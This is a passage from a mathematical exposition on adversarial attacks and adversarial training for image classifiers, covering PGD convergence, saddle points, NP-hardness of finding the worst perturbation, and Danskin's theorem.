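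Even if every condition held, the guarantee would be weak. At an image with exactly $k$ changed pixels, Bouligand stationarity restricts the gradient only at those pixels, so a search can settle on a poor choice of pixels, just as PGD stays at (1, 0) on the cross. Croce and Hein had a similar worry about building up a change one pixel at a time, because early choices may be bad. Their gradient-free alternative, CornerSearch, tries extreme colours at every pixel separately, ranks the results and tests random combinations that favour the best ones. They report that it outperformed existing attacks, including gradient-based ones.

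Later work also found plain PGD inadequate on these sets. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) calls using it directly suboptimal, and *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports that networks trained with Croce and Hein's version have poor robustness against stronger sparse attacks. Getting stuck on the wrong pixels is a plausible cause, though neither finding separates this from the effects of kinks or short searches. Replacing the pixel count with the convex $\ell_1$ ball would make the theory for convex sets apply again, but it would change the problem because perturbations within an $\ell_1$ budget are not always sparse, as *Sparse-PGD* notes.

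## Saddle points, local maxima and the limits of any inner search

Even with unlimited time, the convergence theorem for a smooth function on a convex set guarantees only a stationary point. That point may be a saddle or a local optimum far worse than the global one. Constraints make saddles harder to avoid, because PGD can then converge to one from a whole region of starting points. Local optima are the more serious limit, and no choice of algorithm removes it, because no efficient search can find the worst perturbation for every ReLU network unless P = NP.

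### A saddle that attracts a whole region

Without constraints, gradient descent seldom ends at a strict saddle, a stationary point with an allowed direction along which the function improves to second order. Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that, with a small enough fixed step size $\eta$, the set of starting points that lead to strict saddles has zero volume. Near the saddle, each step multiplies the distance along a direction of curvature $-c$ by $1 + \eta c$, so an iterate with even a tiny component in that direction eventually moves away.

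PGD behaved the same way in the earlier example on a square, where only the starts on one line led to the saddle. A single linear constraint can change this, as Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn (2018), in *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization*, show with the problem

$$\min_{x,y}\; f(x,y) = -xy\,e^{-x^2-y^2} + \tfrac12 y^2 \quad\text{subject to } x + y \le 0.$$

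The allowed set is the half-plane below the line $y = -x$. The gradient at the origin is zero, and $f(-t,-t)$ is about $-t^2/2$ for small $t$, so the origin is a strict saddle. The value of $f$ there is 0, while the minimum is about −0.073, near (−0.71, −0.31).

Suppose PGD is at a point $(x, -x)$ on the edge, with $x > 0$. The gradient step leads to a point outside the set whose coordinates sum to $\eta x$, and projection subtracts $\eta x/2$ from each. The result is on the edge again, with first coordinate

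$$x' = x\Big(1 - \frac{\eta}{2} - \eta\,(1-2x^2)\,e^{-2x^2}\Big).$$

The expression $(1-2x^2)e^{-2x^2}$ lies between about −0.14 and 1. For step sizes below 2/3, the factor multiplying $x$ is therefore positive and at most $1 - 0.36\eta$, so PGD converges along the edge to the saddle. From (0.5, −0.5) with η = 0.5, the first coordinate goes from 0.5 to 0.299, 0.122, 0.034 and 0.009.

The edge has zero area, but a single PGD step can move a region of positive area onto it. Nouiehed and colleagues prove that, for every fixed step size below 2/3, there is a small square with its upper right corner at (0.5, −0.5) where every starting point reaches the edge in one step and then converges to the origin. With η = 0.5, a square with sides of 0.08 is small enough. PGD from a random start can therefore converge to the saddle with positive probability.

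The function takes the same value at $(x,y)$ and $(-x,-y)$, so it has a second, equally deep valley near (0.71, 0.31), outside the allowed set. Unconstrained gradient descent from the square ends in that valley. The gradient steps in PGD also lead toward it, but projection cancels the outward part of each step and leaves only the motion along the edge, where the origin is a minimum.

### Which saddles PGD avoids

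For step sizes below $1/L$, an unconstrained gradient step never maps two different points to the same point, and only a set of zero volume can map onto a set of zero volume. The proof for unconstrained descent uses this to extend its conclusion from the neighbourhood of a saddle to the whole space. Projection breaks this property because it can map a region with positive volume onto the boundary of the constraint set, which has zero volume.

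Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, restore it by moving only a fraction κ of the way to the next PGD point:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,w_t + \kappa\,P_C\big(w_t - \eta\nabla f(w_t)\big).$$

On a convex set with η = 1/L, any κ below 1/3 is small enough. They prove that, from almost every start, this damped version can converge only to a local minimum, provided every other stationary point is an "active" strict saddle. A saddle on the edge of a half-plane is "active" if the function curves down along the edge and the negative gradient is non-zero and points out of the half-plane.

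The counterexample has no such force because its gradient at the saddle is zero, so the theorem does not cover it. Damping does not help there either. With η = 0.5, points near the edge and just to the right of the origin approach the edge faster than they approach the origin, so they remain trapped.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy show that such degenerate saddles are rare in one sense. If polynomial equations and inequalities describe the function and the set, adding almost any linear term to the function leaves only local minima and active strict saddles. But adding a linear term to the counterexample shows that this may help very little. Adding $0.01(x+y)$ to $f$ lets PGD leave the edge and descend into the valley. Subtracting the same term makes the origin a true local minimum, so PGD's convergence there counts as a success, even though the value there is still 0 and the barrier between it and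 the valley is only 0.00015 high.

Random noise seems likely to help PGD escape in the example given by Nouiehed and colleagues, although they conjecture that it would not. Close to the origin, $f$ is negative wherever $x$ and $y$ are both negative and $|y|$ is less than about $2|x|$. A small move from the origin in a random direction has more than a one-in-six chance of landing in this wedge, and PGD with a short step size cannot then return, because $f$ would have to rise. In many dimensions, however, the improving directions may form a tiny share of all directions, and finding one can be a hard problem.

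### Checking for a saddle is NP-hard

Suppose the feasible region is the set of points with non-negative coordinates, and the gradient is zero at its corner, the origin. Let $Q$ be the matrix of second derivatives there. The origin is second-order stationary if $d^\top Q d \ge 0$ for every direction $d$ with non-negative entries. Checking this condition is NP-hard, although without the sign constraint on $d$ it could be checked quickly from the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$.

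Nouiehed and colleagues prove this with the stable-set problem, which asks whether a graph has $t$ vertices with no edge between any two of them. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of joined vertices and 0 elsewhere, let $I$ be the identity matrix and $E$ the matrix of all ones, and set

$$Q = \big(t - \tfrac12\big)(I + A) - E.$$

If $d$ is 1 on a stable set of size $t$ and 0 elsewhere, then $d^\top(I+A)d = t$, so $d^\top Q d = (t-\tfrac12)t - t^2 = -t/2$. For example, in a path of three vertices with $t = 2$, the direction $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $-1$. If the graph has no stable set of size $t$, no non-negative $d$ makes $d^\top Q d$ negative. A fast check for second-order stationarity would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a graph has a stable set of size $t$.

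Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that the check is hard when it must be exponentially accurate. In the newer construction, which uses a graph with $n$ vertices, a stable set of size $t$ guarantees a unit direction with curvature below roughly $-1/(2n^{1.5})$, so the check is still hard at moderate accuracy.

On a box, the difficulty comes from coordinates that sit at a limit while their partial derivative is zero. A coordinate that the descent direction pushes against its limit is harmless, because moving it inward raises the function to first order. *SNAP* (Lu, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2019) shows that in a generic problem with linear constraints, every constraint that holds with equality at a stationary point has a nonzero multiplier, which on a box means that every coordinate at a limit is pushed against it. The counterexample lacks this property, called strict complementarity.

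### Methods that escape under extra assumptions

The guarantees an algorithm can give depend on the definition of second-order stationarity. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) compares two definitions from earlier work. The weaker one tests curvature only along directions that keep every active constraint active, which takes an eigenvalue computation. The stronger one tests curvature along every allowed direction that does not raise the function to first order. The origin of the counterexample passes the weaker test because the curvature along the edge is +3/2. It fails the stronger test because the curvature along $(-1,-1)$, scaled to unit length, is −1/2.

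Lu and colleagues' SNAP algorithm looks for points that meet the weaker definition. It takes ordinary PGD steps while the gradient mapping is large. Once the mapping is small, it searches along a direction of negative curvature that respects the active constraints, and either lowers the function by a guaranteed amount or reaches a new constraint. SNAP needs on the order of $\tau^{-2.5}$ iterations to reduce the gradient mapping to $\tau$ and any remaining negative curvature to $\sqrt\tau$. The two definitions agree at exact stationary points with strict complementarity, but without strict complementarity SNAP can stop at a strict saddle like the one above.

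Nouiehed and colleagues use a second-order version of Frank-Wolfe to seek points that meet the stronger definition. Each iteration computes the best first-order direction and the best curvature direction, and takes whichever is predicted to give the larger decrease. For a gradient tolerance $\tau_1$ and a curvature tolerance $\tau_2$, the method needs on the order of $\max\{\tau_1^{-2}, \tau_2^{-3}\}$ iterations. However, finding the best curvature direction is the NP-hard problem just described. An exhaustive search can solve it when there are few linear constraints, but the time grows exponentially with their number, and the box around one CIFAR-10 image has 6,144. *Scalable First-Order Interior Point Trust Region Algorithms for Linearly Constrained Optimization* (2026) instead uses a method that moves through the interior of the allowed set, with a randomised procedure that finds a direction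 of negative curvature with high probability.

Approximate tests can also pass right beside a saddle. Nouiehed and colleagues give the example

$$f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2x_3^2 + x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2x_3,$$

with $x_1 \ge 0$ and with $x_2$ and $x_3$ between −1 and 0. At the origin, lowering $x_3$ meets curvature −4. At (0, −0.001, 0), lowering $x_3$ raises the function at rate 0.0005 to begin with, so even the stronger definition excludes that direction, and the worst curvature along the remaining ones is about −0.00007. Yet moving $x_3$ all the way to −1 would lower the function by almost 2. Their algorithm therefore also considers directions with a slight first-order cost, and reduces the permitted cost as it goes.

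All these guarantees require continuous second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. They apply to a search that adds curvature steps on a smooth network, but not to the signed PGD used in adversarial training.

### Local maxima and random restarts

A search that escapes every saddle can still stop at a poor local maximum. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) adds a term that pushes a continuous-time version of the search away from saddles, and states a theorem that the result is the best possible attack. The proof checks only the first- and second-order conditions, which identify a local maximum.

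Such a point can be far from the best one. In the earlier example of minimising $-w^2$ on the interval from −1 to 2, the endpoint −1 satisfies both conditions, but the value at 2 is lower.

Random starts give the search a chance of finding the better end. Three ReLU regimes are enough to show how large that chance is:

$$J(x) = \max\{0, x\} + 3\max\{0, -x - 0.5\}, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The loss is flat at 0 between −0.5 and 0, and rises to 1 at the right end and to 1.5 at the left end. Plain PGD and signed PGD behave alike here.

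| Random start | Probability | Where the search ends | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and −0.5 | 1/4 | −1, the true maximum | 1.5 |
| Between −0.5 and 0 | 1/4 | The starting point | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The Frank-Wolfe gap is zero at all of these end points, so a first-order test cannot distinguish them. If the network misclassifies the input only when the loss exceeds 1.2, three searches in four will make the input look safe when it is not. The probability that ten independent restarts all miss the true maximum is $(3/4)^{10}$, about 6%, and with seventeen restarts it falls below 1%.

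Restarts quickly become less effective as the dimension grows. Let the loss be the sum of $d$ copies of this function, one per pixel. The search then runs independently on each pixel, and a random start leads to the global maximum with probability $(1/4)^d$, which is less than one in a million for ten pixels. For 100 pixels the global maximum is 150. A single search reaches 87.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.4, and the best of ten searches typically reaches about 96. The ten results would be close together and all far too low, so agreement between restarts is weak evidence that a search has found the global maximum. Trained networks may not resemble this sum, so the behavior of restarts on them has to be measured.

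### The exact worst perturbation is NP-hard to find

One might hope for a cleverer search that always finds the global maximum. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks, which means deciding whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output, is NP-complete. The stable-set problem gives a short proof that maximising over a perturbation budget is hard. For a graph with $n$ vertices, take one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 per vertex and let

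$$J(x) = \sum_{i}\max\{0,\, 2x_i - 1\} \;-\!\! \sum_{\text{edges } ij}\!\!\max\{0,\, 2x_i + 2x_j - 2\}.$$

The network has one hidden layer, and its allowed inputs form an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius ½ centered at the point whose coordinates are all ½.

The maximum of $J$ equals the size of the largest stable set. Setting $x_i = 1$ on a stable set and 0 elsewhere adds 1 for each vertex in the set and incurs no penalty, so the maximum is at least that size. To show that it is no larger, call a vertex selected if $x_i > ½$. An edge between two selected vertices subtracts exactly as much as the two vertices add, so only selected vertices with no selected neighbour can make a net positive contribution. Each contributes at most 1, and together they form a stable set. The cross-entropy loss of a two-class network rises with the difference between its scores, so if $J$ is that difference, finding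 the worst perturbation is as hard as maximizing $J$.

The graph with three vertices in a row shows how PGD fails on this network. The maximum is 2, at (1, 0, 1). From (0, 0.6, 0), PGD raises the middle coordinate to 1 and stops at (0, 1, 0), a local maximum with value 1. No small change increases the value, because raising either end coordinate adds a penalty long before it adds any gain.

Even approximating the maximum loss is hard in the worst case. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of $n^{0.99}$ of the largest stable set. The argument above converts any input with loss $v$ into a stable set of at least $v$ vertices, so the same limit applies to attacks on these networks. This limit concerns the hardest networks, and training may produce easier ones. But any guarantee that signed PGD finds the worst perturbation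 would have to use some property of the network that these constructions lack.

### Stationary points at very high precision

Finding a stationary point is easier than finding a global maximum, but it also becomes hard at extreme precision. Fearnley and colleagues show that computing an approximate stationary point on the unit square is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, which means every problem in both classes reduces to it.

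Both classes contain problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. In a typical PPAD problem, the solver starts with one end of a path in an enormous graph and must find another end. In a typical PLS problem, the solver has an enormous set of candidates, a value for each and a rule that proposes a replacement, and must find a candidate that the rule does not improve. Following the path or the rule always leads to a solution, but it may take exponentially many steps.

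PGD on a box fits both descriptions. Its step is a continuous map from the box to itself, so it has a fixed point, and finding one is a PPAD problem. With a small enough step size, each step also lowers the function, which makes the search a PLS problem. To prove completeness, Fearnley and colleagues work in the other direction, drawing the edges of a PPAD graph as paths across the square, with the function falling along some and rising along others. An unwanted stationary point appears wherever a falling path meets a rising one, and they hide it in a labyrinth so that locating it requires solving a PLS problem.

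Given any two problems, one from each class, an efficient algorithm for finding stationary points would therefore solve at least one of them. Computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. However, finding stationary points is unlikely to be NP-hard, because solutions always exist and can be checked efficiently, and if a problem like that were NP-hard, NP would equal co-NP.

Requiring a second-order stationary point makes the problem as hard as any in PLS. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove this on the unit square for both definitions, even when every approximately stationary point lies well away from the edges, so constraints are not the only source of difficulty. It follows that, unless PLS is contained in PPAD ∩ PLS, no efficient, continuous update rule can guarantee that all its approximate fixed points are second-order stationary. The function $(x^2-1)^2$, which has minima at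 −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, gives some intuition. A continuous rule that always moves downhill must step left just to the left of 0 and right just to the right of it, so it cannot move at 0.

This is consistent with PGD's bound of order $1/\tau^2$ steps, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. A tolerance of $10^{-k}$ takes about $k$ digits to write, and the bound is then of order $10^{2k}$ steps, which is exponential in the input length. Fearnley and colleagues' hardness result applies only at exponentially small tolerances, since PGD is efficient at moderate ones in any dimension. The two-player version of the problem is hard even at moderate tolerances.

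An attack on an image with 256 levels per pixel does not need such precision, so this hardness matters little to the inner problem. The stable-set network is a more relevant obstacle, because it is hard to determine whether its maximum loss reaches a given whole number or only the one below.

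## Training on an inexact worst case: what the theorems allow

Once the inner search has returned a change $\hat\delta$ to an image, adversarial training holds it fixed and moves the weights against

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y).$$

But training aims to lower a different function, the worst-case loss

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S(x)} J(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

When the weights change, the worst perturbation usually changes too, but the update does not account for this change. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives conditions under which leaving it out is valid.

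### Danskin's theorem

Suppose the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and the weight gradient of $J$ exists and varies continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. Let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. Then for every direction $h$ in weight space,

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} \langle h, \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\rangle,$$

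where $\varphi'(\theta;h)$ is the one-sided derivative, the rate at which $\varphi$ changes as the weights leave $\theta$ along $h$. If there is only one maximiser, $\varphi$ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals the gradient that the training loop computes.

The worst-case loss $\varphi$ is never below the loss at a fixed maximiser, and the two are equal at $\theta$, so $\varphi$ rises at least as fast as the loss at each maximiser. The reverse bound uses the worst perturbations at $\theta + th$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, these have a limit point in the allowed set. By continuity, it is a maximiser at $\theta$, and $\varphi$ cannot rise faster than the loss at that maximiser.

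For example, let $J = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, where the weight $\theta$ and the perturbation $\delta$ both lie between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is $\delta = \theta$, so the maximum of $J$ over $\delta$ is $\varphi = \theta^2/2$, which has slope $\theta$. Differentiating $J$ with respect to $\theta$ while holding $\delta$ fixed gives $\delta$, which also equals $\theta$ at the worst perturbation. The maximiser moves as fast as the weight does, but $J$ is flat in $\delta$ at its peak, so this movement has no first-order effect on $J$.

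### One maximiser is not enough

Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from the theorem: if the weight gradient at any one maximiser is not zero, stepping against it lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof sets $h$ equal to that gradient and obtains $\varphi'(\theta;h) \ge \|h\|_2^2 > 0$. This is correct, but it only shows that $\varphi$ rises along $h$. A smooth function would then fall along $-h$, while a function with a kink can rise in both directions. For the direction that training takes, Danskin's theorem gives

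$$\varphi'(\theta; -h) = -\min_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} \langle h, \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\rangle,$$

so the step goes downhill only if $h$ makes an acute angle with the weight gradient at every maximiser.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example increases the worst-case loss at every learning rate. Lecture slides by co-author Cevher (*Mathematics of Data*, 2023) give a very small counterexample, in which the worst-case loss is the maximum of $\theta\delta$ over $\delta$ between −1 and 1, which is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1 with respect to $\theta$, and a step of size $\eta$ against it raises the worst-case loss from 0 to $\eta$.

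Since 0 is already the minimum of $|\theta|$, no direction could have worked there. The corollary also fails where improvement is possible. Take two weights and

$$J = \theta_1 + 2\delta\theta_2 + \delta^2 - 1, \qquad -1\le\delta\le1,$$

for which $\varphi = \theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|$. When $\theta_2 = 0$, the maximisers are $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). From the weights (1, 0), a step of 0.1 against the first gradient leads to (0.9, −0.2). The loss at $\delta = 1$ falls from 1 to 0.5, but the loss at $\delta = -1$ rises from 1 to 1.3. For a general step size the worst-case loss becomes $1 + 3\eta$, so a smaller learning rate only makes the damage smaller. A step of 0.1 against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), leads to (0.9, 0) and lowers both losses to 0.9.

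### Whether ties matter in training

Exact ties of this kind are rare. Under Danskin's conditions, $\varphi$ has a gradient at almost every choice of weights. Wherever it does, the loss has the same weight gradient at every maximiser, so the corollary holds.

But near a tie, this is true only for tiny steps. At (1, 0.001), the only worst perturbation is $\delta = 1$ and the worst-case loss is 1.002. Any step longer than about 0.0013 against the gradient of the loss there raises the worst-case loss, and a step of 0.1 raises it to 1.298. Training also tends to create near ties, because lowering the highest peak of the loss brings it level with the next one. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show that searches from different starting points typically end at distinct perturbations with similar losses.

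A step that raises the worst-case loss can still be useful. After the bad step to (0.9, −0.2), the worst perturbation is $\delta = -1$, and a step of 0.1 against its gradient leads to (0.8, 0). Together, the two steps lower the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.8, as much as two steps against the average gradient would.

A general argument explains this. Suppose that for each fixed perturbation $J$ is smooth in the weights, with constant $\rho$, and let $g$ be the weight gradient at one maximiser $\delta^*$. For any other weights $\theta'$,

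$$\varphi(\theta') \ge J(\theta', x+\delta^*, y) \ge \varphi(\theta) + \langle g, \theta'-\theta\rangle - \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|_2^2 .$$

It follows that $\varphi$ is $\rho$-weakly convex and that $g$ belongs to its Clarke subdifferential. If the gradients are bounded, the earlier theorem on the subgradient method applies to the outer problem. Training that uses one exact maximiser per update then takes on the order of $1/\tau^4$ steps to get close to a nearly stationary point, even though single steps may increase $\varphi$. The corollary's failure is therefore less harmful than it might seem, and Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not appear to matter in practice.

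### Latorre and colleagues' corrected direction

Latorre and colleagues' alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several adversarial examples for each image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a paper on language classifiers, sets out the construction. Let $g_1,\dots,g_m$ be the weight gradients at $m$ adversarial examples. DDi finds the shortest vector among their weighted averages,

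$$v = \sum_j \alpha_j g_j \quad\text{with } \alpha \text{ minimising } \Big\|\sum_j\alpha_j g_j\Big\|_2,\quad \alpha_j\ge0,\ \sum_j\alpha_j = 1,$$

and steps along $-v/\|v\|_2$.

The vector $v$ is the projection of the origin onto a convex set, so the angle property from the convergence proof for plain PGD gives $\langle v, g_j\rangle \ge \|v\|_2^2$ for every $j$. If $v \ne 0$, a short enough step along $-v$ lowers the loss at all $m$ examples. If $v = 0$, no direction lowers all $m$ losses to first order.

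For the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), the shortest vector is their average, (1, 0). For (1, 4) and (1, −1), the average is (1, 1.5), which has inner product −0.5 with the second gradient, so stepping against the average raises the second loss. The shortest vector is (1, 0), with weights 1/5 and 4/5.

The guarantee covers only the examples that the searches found. It can fail even for those in the 2024 account, which uses one set of weights $\alpha$ for a whole batch of images. Suppose the network has a single parameter and each of two images has two examples tied for the highest loss. The gradients are −3 and 3 for the first image's examples, and 5 and −1 for the second's. Pairing them in that order gives batch averages of 1 and 1, so $v = 1$. A step in the direction −1 then raises the first image's worst-case loss at rate 3 and the second's at rate 1.

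Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, DDi increased robustness faster early in training than ordinary adversarial training did, and was more stable. These networks had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature by its mean and spread over the batch. With ReLU activations and batch normalisation, ordinary adversarial training still did better, and they acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why.

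ReLU and batch normalisation both break assumptions of the theory. ReLU makes the loss non-smooth, and batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of the others, so the inner problem no longer splits into one search per image. The experiment shows that a better descent direction can speed up the start of training where the theory applies. It is not evidence that the false corollary is what limits the networks people normally train.

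### When the search misses the maximum

The analysis so far assumes that the search finds a global maximiser. Mądry and colleagues knew that signed PGD may stop at a local one, but argued that Danskin's theorem is still useful. They restrict the allowed set to a region around the local maximum where that maximum is also global. The theorem then implies that the update lowers the worst-case loss within that region, so training makes progress against the adversarial example it has found.

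Even when there are no ties, the argument guarantees a decrease only in the loss at the perturbation the search finds. If the loss at $\delta = -1$ in the two-weight example is raised by 0.1, that point becomes the only worst perturbation, but the search could still find the local maximum at $\delta = 1$. In that case, a step of 0.1 from the weights (1, 0) lowers the loss at $\delta = 1$ from 1 to 0.5 but raises the true worst-case loss from 1.1 to 1.4.

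Mądry and colleagues also point to their training curves, which show the loss at the adversarial examples falling steadily. Those curves measure the loss only at the perturbations the search found, so they can underestimate the worst-case loss and could fall even while the loss at a missed maximum rose. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states more cautiously that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but that adversarial training seems to give good robustness in practice against the kind of perturbation used in training.

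A guarantee is possible for an inexact search if the loss at $\hat\delta$ is at most $\zeta$ below the true maximum. The inequality for $\varphi(\theta')$ above still holds with $\zeta$ subtracted from the right-hand side, and the proof for the subgradient method still works with one extra term. As training continues and the step size shrinks, the upper bound on the average squared gradient of the Moreau envelope tends to $4\rho\zeta$ instead of zero.

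This result needs no concavity in the pixels. It does need a bound on the distance to the global maximum, and on a general ReLU network that is NP-hard to compute. What a program can check cheaply is a first-order measure such as the Frank-Wolfe gap, which may be zero at a useless point. Liang and colleagues give the example

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{-1\le x'\le 1}\ \max\{\theta x', 0\}^2,$$

the squared error of one ReLU unit on a data point with input 0 and target 0. At $\theta = 1$ the worst input is $x' = 1$, with loss 1 and weight gradient 2. But $x' = 0$ is also stationary, and its weight gradient is zero, so training on it leaves the network unchanged.

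Here the clean input is 0, so a search that starts there never moves. Every point between −1 and 0 is also stationary, so half of all uniform random starts fail too. The other half reach $x' = 1$. With a fresh random start in each pass, training would make progress on about half its updates instead of stopping permanently.

### Danskin's theorem with kinks

ReLU and max-pooling also put kinks in the loss as a function of the weights, and Danskin's original theorem requires a continuous weight gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have zero volume, so training will never land on one. Even if the gradient exists wherever training lands, a step can still cross a kink, and beyond it the gradient from the start of the step may be a poor guide.

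Liang and colleagues state a version for non-smooth losses. In outline, it requires $J$ to be locally Lipschitz in the weights, uniformly over the perturbations, with suitable semicontinuity, and to be Clarke regular in the weights everywhere. Its conclusion is

$$\partial\varphi(\theta) = \mathrm{conv}\,\{\partial_\theta J(\theta, x+\delta, y) : \delta\in S^*(\theta)\},$$

where $\partial$ denotes the Clarke subdifferential and conv the set of all weighted averages. Any weight gradient at one exact maximiser is then a valid subgradient of the worst-case loss. This doesn't make it a descent direction, but subgradient methods do not need one.

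The most demanding condition is Clarke regularity, which requires the Clarke directional derivative to equal the ordinary one-sided derivative in every direction. The Clarke derivative is the largest limiting slope in a given direction, measured from points near $\theta$ as well as from $\theta$ itself. The function $|\theta|$ is regular at 0, but $-|\theta|$ is not. In the rightward direction, the ordinary derivative of $-|\theta|$ at 0 is $-1$, while its Clarke derivative is $1$ because the function rises at rate 1 just to the left of 0.

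Losses of ReLU networks can have downward kinks like this one, as the squared error of a single ReLU unit did in an earlier example. The non-smooth theorem therefore does not cover ReLU networks in general.

Its conclusion can also fail without regularity. Suppose there are two perturbations, one with loss $-|\theta|$ and one with loss 0. The worst-case loss is 0 for every $\theta$, so its only subgradient is 0. But at $\theta = 0$ the two perturbations tie, and the first has subgradients from −1 to 1. A training step that uses the first perturbation could therefore follow a subgradient of 1 even though the worst-case loss is constant.

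### A convergence theorem based on the Frank-Wolfe gap

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, prove a theorem that uses the Frank-Wolfe gap, a quantity that the training loop can compute. They make three assumptions:

- The weight gradient of $J$ changes by at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ times a change in the weights and $L_{\theta x}$ times a change in the image. The pixel gradient changes by at most $L_{x\theta}$ times a change in the weights.
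- Over the allowed perturbations of each image, $J$ is $\mu$-strongly concave, so it curves downwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction.
- The gradient computed on a random batch has variance at most $\sigma^2$.

Let $x^*$ be the worst allowed version of an image and $\hat x$ the version that the search returns, with gap at most $\tau$. Strong concavity gives

$$\mu\|\hat x - x^*\|_2^2 \le \langle\nabla_x J(x^*), \hat x - x^*\rangle + \langle\nabla_x J(\hat x), x^* - \hat x\rangle .$$

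The first term on the right is at most zero, because $x^*$ is a maximum and no allowed direction leads uphill from it. The second is one of the first-order improvements over which the gap takes its maximum, so it is at most $\tau$. Hence

$$\|\hat x - x^*\|_2 \le \sqrt{\tau/\mu},$$

and the weight gradient at $\hat x$ differs from the one at $x^*$ by at most $L_{\theta x}\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$.

Strong concavity also makes the maximiser unique, so there are no ties and Danskin's theorem gives an ordinary gradient. A similar calculation shows that the maximiser moves by at most $L_{x\theta}/\mu$ times the change in the weights. The worst-case loss is therefore smooth, with constant

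$$L_\varphi = L_{\theta\theta} + \frac{L_{\theta x}L_{x\theta}}{\mu}.$$

What remains is gradient descent on a smooth function with a slightly wrong gradient. Let $\Phi$ be the average of $\varphi$ over the training images, and let $e$ be the error in its gradient. Without batch noise, a step of size $\eta \le 1/L_\varphi$ satisfies

$$\Phi(\theta_{t+1}) \le \Phi(\theta_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)\|_2^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\|e\|_2^2 .$$

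Summing over the steps bounds the average squared gradient by a term that shrinks with the length of training, plus $L_{\theta x}^2\tau/\mu$. The proof with batch noise follows the same lines and doubles the second term. If $\Delta$ is the initial value of $\Phi$ minus its minimum, then after $T \ge \Delta L_\varphi/\sigma^2$ updates with a suitable fixed learning rate,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)\|_2^2 \le 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L_\varphi\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\tau}{\mu}.$$

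Longer training removes the first term, but only a better search can lower the second. Halving the bound on the error in the weight gradient requires cutting the gap to a quarter. The proof adds up the errors of all the updates, so $\tau$ can also be the average gap over training. The theorem therefore allows a loose search in the early stages, which Wang and colleagues recommend based on experiments, if later searches are tight enough.

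The theorem assumes a given gap and does not prove that signed PGD reaches it. The earlier loss $-(x-0.25)^2$ is strongly concave with $\mu = 2$, as the theorem requires, but signed PGD ends up alternating between two points, and the gap never falls below 0.08 however long the search runs. At a gap of 0.08, the bound on the perturbation error is 0.2, and the actual error is 0.05.

### Testing the strong concavity assumption

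Assuming strong concavity removes what makes the inner problem hard. A strongly concave loss has exactly one local maximum in the box, and plain PGD finds it quickly from any start. The NP-hardness results then no longer apply, random starts are unnecessary, and maximisers cannot tie. In Liang and colleagues' example, the loss is convex in the input, so the assumption does not hold. The first step of the proof then fails, because the gap at $x' = 0$ is zero but the distance to the worst input is 1.

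Measurements by Mądry and colleagues contradict the assumption. They found many well-separated local maxima in the boxes around single images, and the loss dipped along the segments between them, whereas a concave function never falls below the straight line between two of its values. ReLU networks also violate the assumption because their cross-entropy loss is convex between kinks, so no positive $\mu$ exists for any budget.

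Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU and max-pooling violate the exact conditions of Danskin's theorem. They defend their smoothness assumption with results showing that the loss of very wide networks is "semi-smooth". Those results concern the loss as a function of the weights, so they do not establish the conditions on the loss as a function of the pixels.

A small gap can also imply a small error without strong concavity. Suppose that each partial derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel keeps the same sign throughout the box and has absolute value at least $b$. The worst image is then a corner. The gap is the sum over pixels of the absolute derivative times the pixel's distance from its value at that corner. It is therefore at least $b$ times the total distance to the corner, so the perturbation error is at most $\tau/b$. This bound is proportional to the gap rather than its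 square root, and it holds for a linear loss, where $\mu = 0$ and Wang and colleagues' bound is infinite. A nearly linear network could plausibly satisfy the condition for pixels with a clear effect on the loss, but the condition fails if the derivative changes sign for even one pixel.

### A distance penalty in place of the budget

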